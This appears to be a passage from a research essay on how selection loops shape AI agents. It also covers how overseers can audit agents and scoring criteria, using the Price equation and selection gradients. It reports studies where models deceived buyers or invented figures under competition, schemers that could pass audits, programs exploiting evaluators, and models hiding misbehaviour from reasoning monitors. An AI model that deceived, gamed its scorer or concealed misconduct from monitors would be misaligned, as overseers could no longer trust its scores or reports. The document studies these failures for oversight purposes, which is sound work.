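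Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that no habit is useful in more than one kind of situation. But it explains why chess programs search. Chess has far too many positions for a program to have a prepared answer to each, and a program that relies on general habits, such as bringing the knights out early, can miss that its queen is about to be captured. A commenter under the online essay *Optimisation* similarly guesses that when conditions vary so much locally that adapting on the spot is easier than preparing for everything, selection in general produces agents that make predictions.

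Search can also be the simpler solution to a single problem. A list of every turn in a very long maze may be longer than a program that can solve any maze, so a process that favours short programs could produce a maze-solver after training on only one maze.

However, search needs computation each time the agent acts. Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalising computing time favours habits, while letting agents store intermediate results favours search. The token market imposed such a penalty, so it would have selected against agents that thought ahead.

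A selection loop may also fail to produce an agent that searches, even if such an agent would score best. A partial planning procedure may score no better than having none, and a loop that progresses only by small improvements will then discard it.

This obstacle matters less for agents built on language models. The language model can already make plans, so adding one sentence to a prompt may be enough to make an agent consider several options before acting, which means $f(x)$ in the toy model is small. The sceptic's reply is therefore stronger for a population of language-model agents doing long and varied jobs than for the neural networks trained from scratch that Hubinger and colleagues mostly had in mind.

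### The case for habits

Predicting distant effects takes a lot of computation, which *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* gives as a reason why selection can do without foresight. The same difficulty counts against agents that plan. Developers spend months and vast amounts of computing power training a model, but the model then has to answer users within seconds, using little computation. Selection should therefore tend to leave it with habits that usually work.

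The essay also distinguishes planning for particular tasks from organising all of one's conduct around a single lasting goal. Someone may plan a holiday carefully without treating eating, sleeping and working as steps toward one overriding goal. DragonGod expects selection to produce the first but not the second. After discussing this with him, one commenter accepted that powerful AI systems would use habits for most decisions, but still thought explicit reasoning would work best in new situations.

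The argument about how much computation planning takes has lost some force, since many language-model agents now write out long chains of reasoning before they act. The distinction between kinds of planning still matters to an auditor, because a coding agent may plan a repair in detail and skip a safety check out of habit. An audit would correctly find that the agent's goal is to repair the program, but selection could be spreading the habit of skipping the check.

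*Selection Theorems*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes looking for theorems about which kinds of agent selection favours across broad classes of environments. The best-known existing results, called coherence theorems, show that an agent's choices are equivalent to maximising an expected score if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. The post says that both the assumptions and the conclusions fit real agents poorly. The theorems also describe an agent's choices rather than its internal workings, so an agent that meets the conditions need not represent any score internally. A reviewer commenting a couple of years later liked the programme but had seen little research come of it.

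### Several motives for one behaviour

The behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts what will motivate an AI system after training. A motivation affects how the system behaves, and that behaviour affects whether the motivation survives training and developers' decisions about what to keep. The model therefore predicts that the system will have motivations that cause the behaviour that gets them selected.

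Very different motivations can meet this condition. An agent might want a high score for its own sake. It might have some other long-term goal and score well so that developers keep it, which safety researchers call scheming. Or it might have several narrower drives, such as finishing tasks and pleasing users, that combine to produce high-scoring behaviour. Selection cannot separate these agents while they behave identically, so the outcome also depends on which motivations were likely to arise.

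Rare differences in behaviour can still matter over many generations. Suppose half a population wants the score and half has the patchwork. If the score-seekers leave 1% more copies per generation, their share rises from 50% to about 73% after 100 generations.

An auditor can distinguish goals that led to the same behaviour in training by changing the agents' situation. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light will both press as often as they can. If the auditor disconnects the lamp and lets the agents see this, the one that wants light has no reason to keep pressing. A schemer is harder to expose with such a test, because it may recognise the test and behave as the auditor would like.

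### Two cases where competition changed the agents

Competition can also produce misconduct that an audit of one agent can find. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news stories, and were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated readers running on GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred and the reasoning behind it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

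Another model, GPT-4o, checked new messages for misconduct. After the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of contests, and the share that contained invented figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. In the other, the share of Llama's social media posts that contained invented figures fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

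The results depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in speeches still increased but, on average, invented figures in speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

The study also had no neutral control, which would have trained the models on messages picked at random. Under the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, even though its pitches won barely more often. Some of the misconduct may therefore come from the extra training itself rather than from competition.

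This misconduct appears in the output of a single model, so an auditor could find it by comparing each message with its source. A standard calculation suggests that about 500 posts from each version of Qwen would usually reveal the rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% in the second version, and detecting that would take about 36,000 pitches from each version. El and Zou measured only what the models wrote, so it is unclear whether an audit would find a goal of deceiving anyone.

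*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of intent. Two agents bid for a contract, and each has a private profile of its real skills, costs and deadlines. A client agent sees only what the bidders say. In one scenario, a junior web developer needs 21 days for a job that the client wants done in 14. After a session of bidding, a bidder learns whether it won, reflects on why and rewrites its own instructions. A separate auditing agent compares the bidder's statements with its private profile.

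The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, on 50 scenarios. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying, most of the deception was already present before the rewrite: the agents told at least one falsehood in an average of 88% of sessions before it and 94% after.

The average win rate rose from about 6% to 37%, but the starting figure is hard to interpret. The two bidders' reported win rates in those opening contests add up to only about 8%, although the client had instructions to choose one of them. Ying and colleagues also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common, but a single rewrite by one agent can't establish that.

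The agents' reflections show deliberate choices to deceive. In a smaller set of runs, where the instructions permitted lying, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked afterwards, the agents admitted every deception that the auditing agent had found, unless the researchers had encouraged them to deceive during the rewrite. With that encouragement, Gemini admitted 67% and Qwen 70%. An auditor could therefore learn a lot by reading the reflections and revised instructions, or by asking the agents. Agents that had no permission to lie might be less candid.

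Neither experiment involved blind selection on a population of agents. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, the bidding agents changed individually, by reflecting on their results. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, they knew what winning required and could work out how to achieve it. These experiments show that competition can strengthen misconduct that an audit could find, but they don't show that selection alone would have produced it.

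### Whether gradient descent is selection

In El and Zou's method, readers select one of two messages, and gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights to make similar messages more likely. If gradient descent is also a kind of selection, we can learn more about selection loops from research on goals in trained models.

A commenter under *Optimisation* doubts that gradient descent is a form of selection, because selection removes some members of a varied population and gradient descent has no pool of candidates to remove them from. Another commenter replies that each training step can be seen as a choice among all the small steps the model could take, determined by the local slope of the error.

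There is a mathematical result behind this reply. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a neural network whose weights $x$ undergo small random mutations. The procedure always accepts a mutation that lowers the network's error $U$ and sometimes accepts one that raises it. Averaged over many runs, and in the limit of very small mutations, each weight $x_i$ changes as follows:

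$$\frac{d\langle x_i\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation, and $\beta$ sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. This is the equation for gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$.

The result covers one network and one mutant at a time. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Frank connects evolution and gradient descent by starting with a population. As its variants become nearly identical, his law for the population average becomes a rule for updating a single set of parameters. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) builds on Frank's method to derive more advanced training algorithms from evolutionary theory.

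Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to drawing lessons about AI from human evolution. Evolution selects genomes, and each genome builds a brain that learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain makes over a billion updates in twenty years, and anything the person hasn't passed on through culture is lost at death. Developers normally train AI by adjusting one large model directly, so there is no slow outer process with a much faster one inside it.

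Pope's objection weakens the case for treating humans as evidence that training will produce agents with unintended goals, though Hubinger and colleagues offered the comparison only as an analogy. The objection has less force against selection loops that contain learners, such as population-based training, but the comparison with evolution is still loose there because copying an agent preserves most of what it has learned.

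For auditing, what each process changes matters more than whether gradient descent counts as selection. Gradient descent changes the inside of a model, so its results are there for an auditor to examine. A selection loop can change outcomes without changing any agent, as in the safety-check example. The equation linking the two processes doesn't remove this difference, because it describes a single network.

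### Testing for a goal by changing the conditions

*Optimisation* contrasts a hacker looking for a way into a secure system with bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. The hacker can think of another route if one is closed, but a bacterium that resists one drug can't plan for the next, so the population adapts only when a suitable variant appears. The essay claims more generally that behaviour guided by prediction carries over to new conditions, while behaviour that was merely selected often fails in them.

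An auditor can test for this difference by moving a "silent calculator" from the token market into a market that pays for explanations, and telling the agent about the change. An agent with the goal of earning money should start explaining, while one with only a habit of silence, or an instruction to be silent, will probably stay silent and go bankrupt.

Ying and colleagues ran a similar test for a different purpose. They took strategies that agents had developed in one bidding scenario and tried them in nine others. Agents with their original instructions won 11% to 22% of contests. Qwen won every contest with a strategy developed when agents were encouraged to deceive, and 67% with one developed when they were encouraged to be honest. The test was small, but the results are what one would expect from agents that can reason about how to win. A habit that depended on the details of the first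 contract should have done much worse.

A habit that performs poorly in new conditions can still be dangerous. For example, an agent that learned to skip a check that rarely mattered may keep skipping it after conditions change and the check becomes very important.

### What an auditor can infer

If an audit finds a goal, developers can predict more of what the agent will do, including in situations they haven't tested. But they can't assume that the goal matches the selection criterion or that selection produced it. The bidding agents were deceptive before they rewrote anything, and a goal can also come from the model that writes the copies. To attribute a goal to selection, an auditor would need to show that it became more common over the generations but not in a neutral control. Removing the agents that have the goal may not help much if others behave the same way for different reasons.

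How likely an agent is to have a hidden goal after a clean audit depends on how likely it was to have one before. An audit might find 58% of real goals, about the best rate in the AuditBench tests, and never raise a false alarm. If the agents do long, varied jobs with plenty of time to reason, an auditor might begin 60% confident that a given agent has a hidden goal, and a clean result would lower that only to 39%. For agents that answer one kind of question under a tight length limit, the auditor might begin at 5%, and a clean result would lower that to about 2%. The auditor can be far more confident that the second kind of agent has no hidden goal, but agents of that kind resemble those in the token market, where accuracy collapsed.

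## Auditing the selection criterion

Even if every agent passes its audit, an overseer can still ask what the loop selects for. Operators can usually give a stated criterion, which is the score or rule they say decides which agents they keep and copy. The realised criterion is the set of traits that actually predict which agents leave copies, and it may differ from the stated one. For example, a sheepdog breeder who says she breeds for herding, but gives away any dog that barks at night, is also breeding for quietness.

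### How the two criteria come apart

A score usually stands in for something harder to measure, so an agent can raise its score without getting better at the job. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined seven methods that improve agents by rewriting the prompts, memories, instructions or code around a fixed language model. On some benchmarks, these methods raise scores by 10 to 40 percentage points. For each large gain, they looked for the one instruction most responsible and added only that sentence to the original agent.

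Across 27 model-benchmark pairs, the single sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It typically exploited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When the researchers repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The operators meant to select for solving tasks, but the loops had mostly selected for matching the grader.

Where there was no such shortcut, selection was close to random. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Zeng and colleagues compared "skills", written instructions that an agent consults while it works. Choosing between two skills from one test run each picked the better one 49.7% of the time. They also followed sixteen full runs of two methods. The scores recorded during these runs rose by an average of 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. When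 they retested the same agents, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

Many current loops are probably too noisy to select for small improvements, but a noisy loop can still select for a trait that raises the score on nearly every task, as the shortcuts did. Zeng and colleagues also leave open whether the result applies to program searches with exact, repeatable scores, where other researchers have seen gains accumulate.

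Time limits can add a criterion that nobody wrote down. The average skill solved 49.2% of tasks with a two-hour limit but 39.7% with the benchmark's original limits, which cut slow attempts short. A loop that uses the shorter limits therefore selects partly for speed. Staff can also add criteria by hand. Suppose a firm ranks its agents by customer ratings, and an engineer shuts down any agent that sends too many alerts. Agents that report problems will tend to disappear for a reason that the customer ratings don't show.

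Population size can change which agent wins, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) calculates which of five language models would spread in a game where a group must reach a target together or risk a loss. In a population of six, strong selection favoured Qwen3-235B, and groups almost never reached the target. In larger populations facing moderate or high risk, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over. This is probably because, when six agents are the whole population, one that contributes less than the rest does better than all its competitors, even if the group then fails.

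### Selection differentials and gradients

Biologists have a standard method for working out which traits selection acts on, which they owe to Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. It starts from the selection differential, the change in a trait's average that comes from unequal copying. For trait $z_i$, the differential is

$$S_i = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z_i)$$

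where $w$ is relative fitness, the number of copies an agent leaves divided by the population average. This is the first term of the Price equation. It combines direct selection on the trait with indirect selection through correlated traits.

To separate the two, Lande and Arnold fit a regression that predicts relative fitness from all the measured traits at once. The coefficients are the selection gradients:

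$$\boldsymbol{\beta} = \mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{S}$$

Here $\mathbf{S}$ lists the differentials, and the matrix $\mathbf{P}$ records how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together. A trait's gradient is the expected change in relative fitness when that trait rises by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same.

Differentials alone can be misleading. Lande and Arnold analysed 94 bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) gives the figures in standard deviations. Thorax size had a differential of −0.06, so survivors and victims had almost the same average thorax size. But its gradient was 0.58, meaning that among bugs with otherwise similar measurements, those with a larger thorax were more likely to survive. Bugs with a larger thorax also tended to have longer wings, which were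 associated with lower survival (a gradient of −0.74), and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The same method can reveal that a trait changed only because it was correlated with others. In 1977, a drought killed most of the finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, and the survivors had larger beaks and bodies. According to CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, the gradients showed selection for heavier birds and deeper beaks but no evidence of selection for longer beaks. Beak length may have increased only because it was correlated with the other traits.

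An overseer could apply the method to a selection loop as follows:

1. For every agent, log its parent, its traits and the number of copies it leaves. If a program or a person removes it, log the reason.
2. Include traits that the score ignores, such as errors, refusals, skipped checks and alerts sent.
3. Compute each trait's selection differential.
4. Estimate the gradients by regressing relative fitness on all the traits together.
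5. Run a neutral control with the same copying model and instruction, and compare the results.

Logging on this scale is practical. The data behind *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* include the parent, source code, scores and errors of 10,672 programs, along with the prompt that produced each one. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend recording how each choice between candidate updates was made. Together, these records can show whether choices that look reasonable individually add up to a harmful drift.

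The evolutionary coding study also shows why the log should include traits that the score doesn't measure. On its programming-contest problems, the loops received only public test scores. The researchers later ran the best programs on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

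A neutral control reveals biases in copying and also shows how large a differential can arise by chance. If a loop replaces two of its twenty agents at random each round, a trait's average typically shifts by about 0.1 standard deviations per round. Over 25 rounds, these random shifts can add up to about half a standard deviation.

Zeng and colleagues used a statistical version of the same idea. When they kept the best of 100 skills for each task, the estimated success rate was 12.6 points above that of an average skill. After they subtracted the gain that the same procedure would have produced if all 100 skills had been equally good, only a little over 3 points remained.

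### A trait that falls without direct selection

Suppose an overseer measures the cost and accuracy of each agent's answers and standardises both traits, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is 0.82, which comes from the market experiment. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. In one generation, cost has a differential of −1 and accuracy has one of −0.82, so the averages of both fall. The gradients are

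$$\boldsymbol{\beta} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.82 \\ 0.82 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -0.82 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{1-0.82^2}\begin{pmatrix} -1 + 0.82^2 \\ 0.82 - 0.82 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Accuracy has a selection gradient of zero, which means that among agents that cost the same, accurate ones leave as many copies as inaccurate ones. The population's average accuracy still falls, because cheap agents leave more copies and tend to be less accurate.

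If the differential of cost stays at −1 but that of accuracy is different, the overseer should draw a different conclusion:

| Differential of accuracy | Gradient of cost | Gradient of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −1.80 | +0.98 |
| −0.82 | −1.00 | 0 |
| −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.55 |

With a differential of −0.50, the loop already rewards accuracy, but the pressure to cut costs is stronger, and the operators could reduce it. With a differential of −1.00, inaccurate agents do better even at equal cost, which suggests something in the scoring rewards errors. Accuracy falls in all three cases, so someone who tracked only average accuracy could not tell them apart.

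Nobody appears to have published selection gradients for a population of AI agents. Pilgrim and colleagues have released their data, prompts and transcripts, so other researchers could estimate these gradients for the arithmetic market.

The closest measurements come from training single models. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat a model's possible responses as a population, and the change in each response's probability as its fitness. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, and they varied how often the suggestion was right.

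When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it brought no extra reward. The covariances from each training step summed to the total change in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions, to within 0.033.

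This shows that the first term of the Price equation can track a trait that is not part of the reward, at least in a small model with three runs per condition. Soubki and colleagues computed selection differentials, not selection gradients, and they describe the method as a way to account for past changes rather than forecast future ones.

### Changing the criterion

The most direct remedy is to add the neglected trait to the score. In the two-trait example, suppose the operators reward accuracy enough to give it a gradient of $k$ and leave the gradient of cost at −1. The differentials become

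$$S_{\text{accuracy}} = k - 0.82, \qquad S_{\text{cost}} = -1 + 0.82k$$

Accuracy stops falling only when $k$ reaches 0.82. The differential of cost is then about −0.33, so keeping accuracy steady eliminates two thirds of the cost reduction that selection would otherwise produce in that generation. It also requires measuring every agent's accuracy, which may be expensive or impossible.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for harmful traits from the reward. A penalty with a fixed weight can fail when a task becomes valuable enough. In the model in *Alignment by Socialization*, an agent with fixed weights almost always chooses such a task over a rule of conduct, even where people never reward that choice.

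Penalties can also reward concealment. Brennan and his co-authors cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. A selection loop could have the same effect without any agent trying to hide anything. If a penalty depends on what a detector catches, agents that misbehave in ways the detector misses will leave more copies than those it catches.

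Operators can set a minimum accuracy instead of adding a weight for it, and copy no agent that falls below that minimum, however well it scores on profit or anything else. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish an update's estimated usefulness from the evidence of safety and authorisation needed to adopt it. They add that passing such a check shows compliance only with the requirements someone thought to include.

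A minimum that is too strict can stall the loop. In the first round of the arithmetic market, a minimum of 80% accuracy might have left no agents to copy. *Alignment by Socialization* makes the related point that absolute prohibitions can prevent a disastrous violation but do harm if the rule turns out to be wrong.

Agents can also meet a minimum accuracy requirement by luck. If the minimum is 80%, an agent that is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a ten-question test. A hundred-question test reduces that chance to about 2%, but costs ten times as much to run. Among agents that pass, the loop still favours the cheapest, so accuracy will tend to settle just above the minimum.

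Operators can also test a loop before relying on it by running it in a small environment with a known incentive for unwanted behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues did with their prisoner's dilemma.

Such tests require extra runs, including a neutral control, and they cover only the temptations their designers thought of. The test loop also needs the same population size and replacement schedule as the real one, since both affected whether learners failed the prisoner's dilemma test. Agents that recognise the test may behave differently in it. If operators try many versions of a loop and keep one that passes, they are selecting on the test result, so the version they keep may have passed by luck.

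### "The criterion is already known"

An overseer should start by reading the selection criterion, which in many loops is a short program. Someone may object that this makes all of this measurement unnecessary, because a person wrote the criterion and anyone can read it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes in its model that humans control the fitness function.

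But in the same model, the programs determine what their descendants are like, so controlling the fitness function does not settle which traits will spread. A similar conclusion follows from rearranging the equation for the gradients as $\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{P}\boldsymbol{\beta}$. Someone who reads the scoring rule may learn roughly which traits it rewards directly ($\boldsymbol{\beta}$), but the change in each trait also depends on the variation and correlations among the agents ($\mathbf{P}$), which nobody specified.

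Accuracy was not part of the token market's rule, for example. Pilgrim and colleagues could anticipate the collapse because they deliberately chose a task where earlier research had linked accuracy to written working. They expect other correlations to be harder to foresee.

Auditors also can't tell from the rule whether the operators follow it. A time limit may be elsewhere in the software, and an engineer may be shutting down noisy agents without having told anyone.

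A more modest version of the objection is that operators could just track the averages of important traits and step in when one gets worse. That would have caught the collapse in the token market. Gradients become useful when operators have to decide what to change.

### Limits of the method

A regression can account only for the traits in the log. If the overseer in the two-trait example had recorded accuracy but not cost, the gradient of accuracy would have been −0.82 instead of 0. The overseer might then have searched the scoring program for a nonexistent reward for errors. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* gives a biological example. Well-fed animals may have both a larger trait and more offspring, so the trait can appear beneficial even if it is not. Agents that happen to receive easier tasks could create the same false impression.

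Biologists therefore treat a gradient as a hypothesis and test it by experiment where they can. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) describes how Malte Andersson cut and glued the tail feathers of male widowbirds and found that longer tails increased mating success. Such experiments are much easier with AI agents, because an overseer can copy an agent, change one sentence of its prompt and see whether the new version leaves more copies.

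A trait can also affect survival even when its gradient is zero. Suppose a prompt includes an instruction to stay silent, silence lowers token use, and token use determines profit. A regression that includes both the instruction and token use may give the instruction a gradient near zero, even though it is the reason the agent survived. Svensson points out that the standard regression assumes all traits affect fitness in parallel, and that causal chains like this one need a different model.

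Lande and Arnold's method identifies the traits under selection but not the cause of that selection. A negative gradient for token use could come from a charge per token, a time limit or a manager with a small budget. The logged reasons for removal would help distinguish these causes.

Small populations give very uncertain estimates, especially when traits are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.82 and a typical amount of luck in who leaves copies (a standard deviation of 1 in relative fitness), the standard error of an estimated gradient is about 0.4 with 20 agents and about 0.08 with 500. *Estimating (Non)Linear Selection on Reaction Norms* recommends about 500 or more subjects as a rule of thumb for a more complicated model of selection. According to Svensson, published gradients in nature have an average size of 0.16, and the true figure may be as low as 0.05 after allowing for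 sampling error. Even 500 agents would often be too few to detect an effect that small.

Pooling agents from many rounds helps less than it seems to, because related agents resemble one another. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treated each run as one observation.

Correlations between traits can also change while the loop runs. McGlothlin (2010) explains that earlier selection can alter $\mathbf{P}$, so biologists must apply a correction before adding up gradients from successive episodes. Changing the copying model could also alter $\mathbf{P}$. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked fifteen features of a model's internal activity during training. Features initially correlated with reward generally rose, but they levelled off after three to five steps while the model kept improving at its task. An overseer would therefore need to repeat the measurements throughout a run.

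The method is hardest to apply in an open market, where nobody holds the records it needs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who each choose a language model and a general attitude for their assistant, and tend to copy peers with better results. The researchers can see who copied whom because they run the simulation. A real firm that imitates a competitor's agent has no reason to tell anyone. A model developer might see its own customers' prompts and token use, but not their profits or the agents they run on other companies' models. An overseer who doesn't know which agent each new one was copied from, or how many copies each agent produced, can still track how average behaviour changes, but can't tell how much of the change comes from selection.

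## Auditing the agents that do the scoring

An operator can choose a sensible criterion and still select for something else if the scores are wrong. A scoring agent, the AI model or program that supplies the scores, rates some agents too high and others too low. In a one-off test of many agents, these errors tend to cancel out. But a selection loop copies the high scorers, so it favours agents whose scores are too high.

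### The winner's error

Suppose a loop scores 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the winner scores about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so half of the winner's score is error, even though the scorer is unbiased. More generally, if quality has a spread of $s$ and error a spread of $e$, then on average

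$$\text{winner's quality} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} \times \text{winner's score}$$

| Spread of the error | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

A worse scorer therefore makes the loop look more successful while it finds worse candidates.

When a loop keeps whichever candidate scores best, the winning score tends to overstate how good that candidate is, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher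 when it had 256. They found the same problem in GEPA, a prompt optimiser. On one task, its score on 16 questions rose by 38.8 points, while its accuracy on fresh questions rose by 19.2.

Normally distributed errors are a mild case, because very large ones almost never occur. Suppose instead that 1% of candidates contain a trick that adds 10 points to their scores. In a one-off test, this raises the average score by only 0.1 points. In a loop that keeps the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the trick, and the loop will then almost certainly select a candidate that has it. That candidate's true quality will be close to the average, so the selection will be about as good as a random pick.

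### How a trick spreads

When an agent scores well by luck, its copies' scores fall back toward their true quality, because copies don't inherit luck. But if the agent's code or prompt exploits a flaw in the scorer, its copies inherit the exploit and score well too.

If agents with a trick for fooling the scorer always outscore the rest, a loop that keeps only the top quarter each round will spread the trick from 1% of the population to all of it in four rounds. No agent needs to intend to cheat, because the model that writes the copies may have introduced the trick by accident. The loop is then selecting partly for fooling the scorer, whatever its stated criterion.

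A loop that reuses the same test questions falls between these two cases, because a rewrite may inherit answers that happen to suit those questions. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, rewrites accepted in the first generation overstated their gains by an average of 9.1 points. After 11 to 20 generations the overstatement had grown to 13.6 points, far less than if every accepted rewrite had added another nine points. Hu and Tang suggest that an instruction with a lucky score is hard to beat, so the loop is less likely to replace it.

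### Exploits in evolutionary code search

AlphaEvolve's search cannot alter the user's evaluation function, but the programs it produces can still exploit that function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One described a program that defined its own type of list and changed what the list's length meant. Another said runs that seemed to be doing well often turned out to be cheating.

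Before each run, a critique agent scanned the set-up for loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. It was good at catching these common cases, but new exploits still often appeared during runs. The mathematicians would start an exploratory run, look at what it produced, change the evaluation and start again. These accounts come from interviews and messages, and the study doesn't report how many runs contained an exploit.

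Researchers at Google DeepMind encountered both lucky scores and exploits when they used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A probe's score depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training. The researchers believe a large early improvement came from designs that happened to get good random numbers, and they reduced the problem by training each design several times.

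In a separate search for prompts to test Gemini's safeguards, the scorer counted a missing response as a success. Some of the evolved prompts scored well because they produced no response. The researchers changed the scorer to count a missing response as a failure, which reduced the problem.

The method was still useful despite both problems. The probe search closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and a perfect probe. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run and tracking measures that the search is not optimising. For example, a count of completed jobs would have exposed the program that Oved and colleagues found, which scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

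### A second agent that inspects the candidates

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system with a check built into its selection loop. Coding agents write candidate programs, an evaluator scores them, and a separate agent then reads each program to decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars flagged programs from becoming parents, so later candidates are not built from them.

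The test problem was to pack 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum to about 2.88. Programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex reached scores above 10 billion without the check. The best score with the check was 2.636, about the same as AlphaEvolve's.

The checking agent flagged 7.8% of this model's programs in one configuration and 16.6% in another, where the coding agents could look up earlier attempts in a database. It flagged none of the programs written by a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they compared only two models, with two runs per configuration.

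The check did not lead to better programs. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran the loop without it and afterwards discarded every score above 3, the best remaining score was again 2.636. The weaker model did slightly worse with the check than without it. The researchers attribute this to the tokens the check uses, but it reduced the number of candidates only a little, so chance may explain much of the difference.

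The unchecked runs did surprisingly well, because programs with absurd scores should have become the parents of most later programs. Vesper keeps five partly separate populations and draws 30% of parents from the lower scorers, which may have protected the lineages of valid programs.

Discarding scores above 3 works only because geometry limits how high a valid score can be. A firm has no similar way to tell when a customer-service agent's ratings are impossibly high, so it may have to use a checking agent to inspect the work. The checking agent becomes part of the scorer, and any exploit it misses will still spread. The paper gives no rate of missed exploits or false alarms.

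### Language models as judges

Much of agents' work has no exact test, so developers often use a language model to pick the better of two answers. These judges have well-documented biases, but a bias changes which agents the selection loop copies only if it affects some candidates more than others. If a judge gives every agent five extra points, the loop still copies the same agents.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked those from their own exact model higher than other judges did. No doctors assessed the answers, so some of this preference may have been deserved. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that only eight favoured their own answers, while nine rated them too harshly and three were close to neutral.

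Judges can also favour other models from their own family. For *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues collected 9,312 judgements in which four families of open-weight models judged one another's answers. They compared the support each family's answers got from different judges, so that support earned by better answers would not be counted as favouritism. All four families did better with a judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

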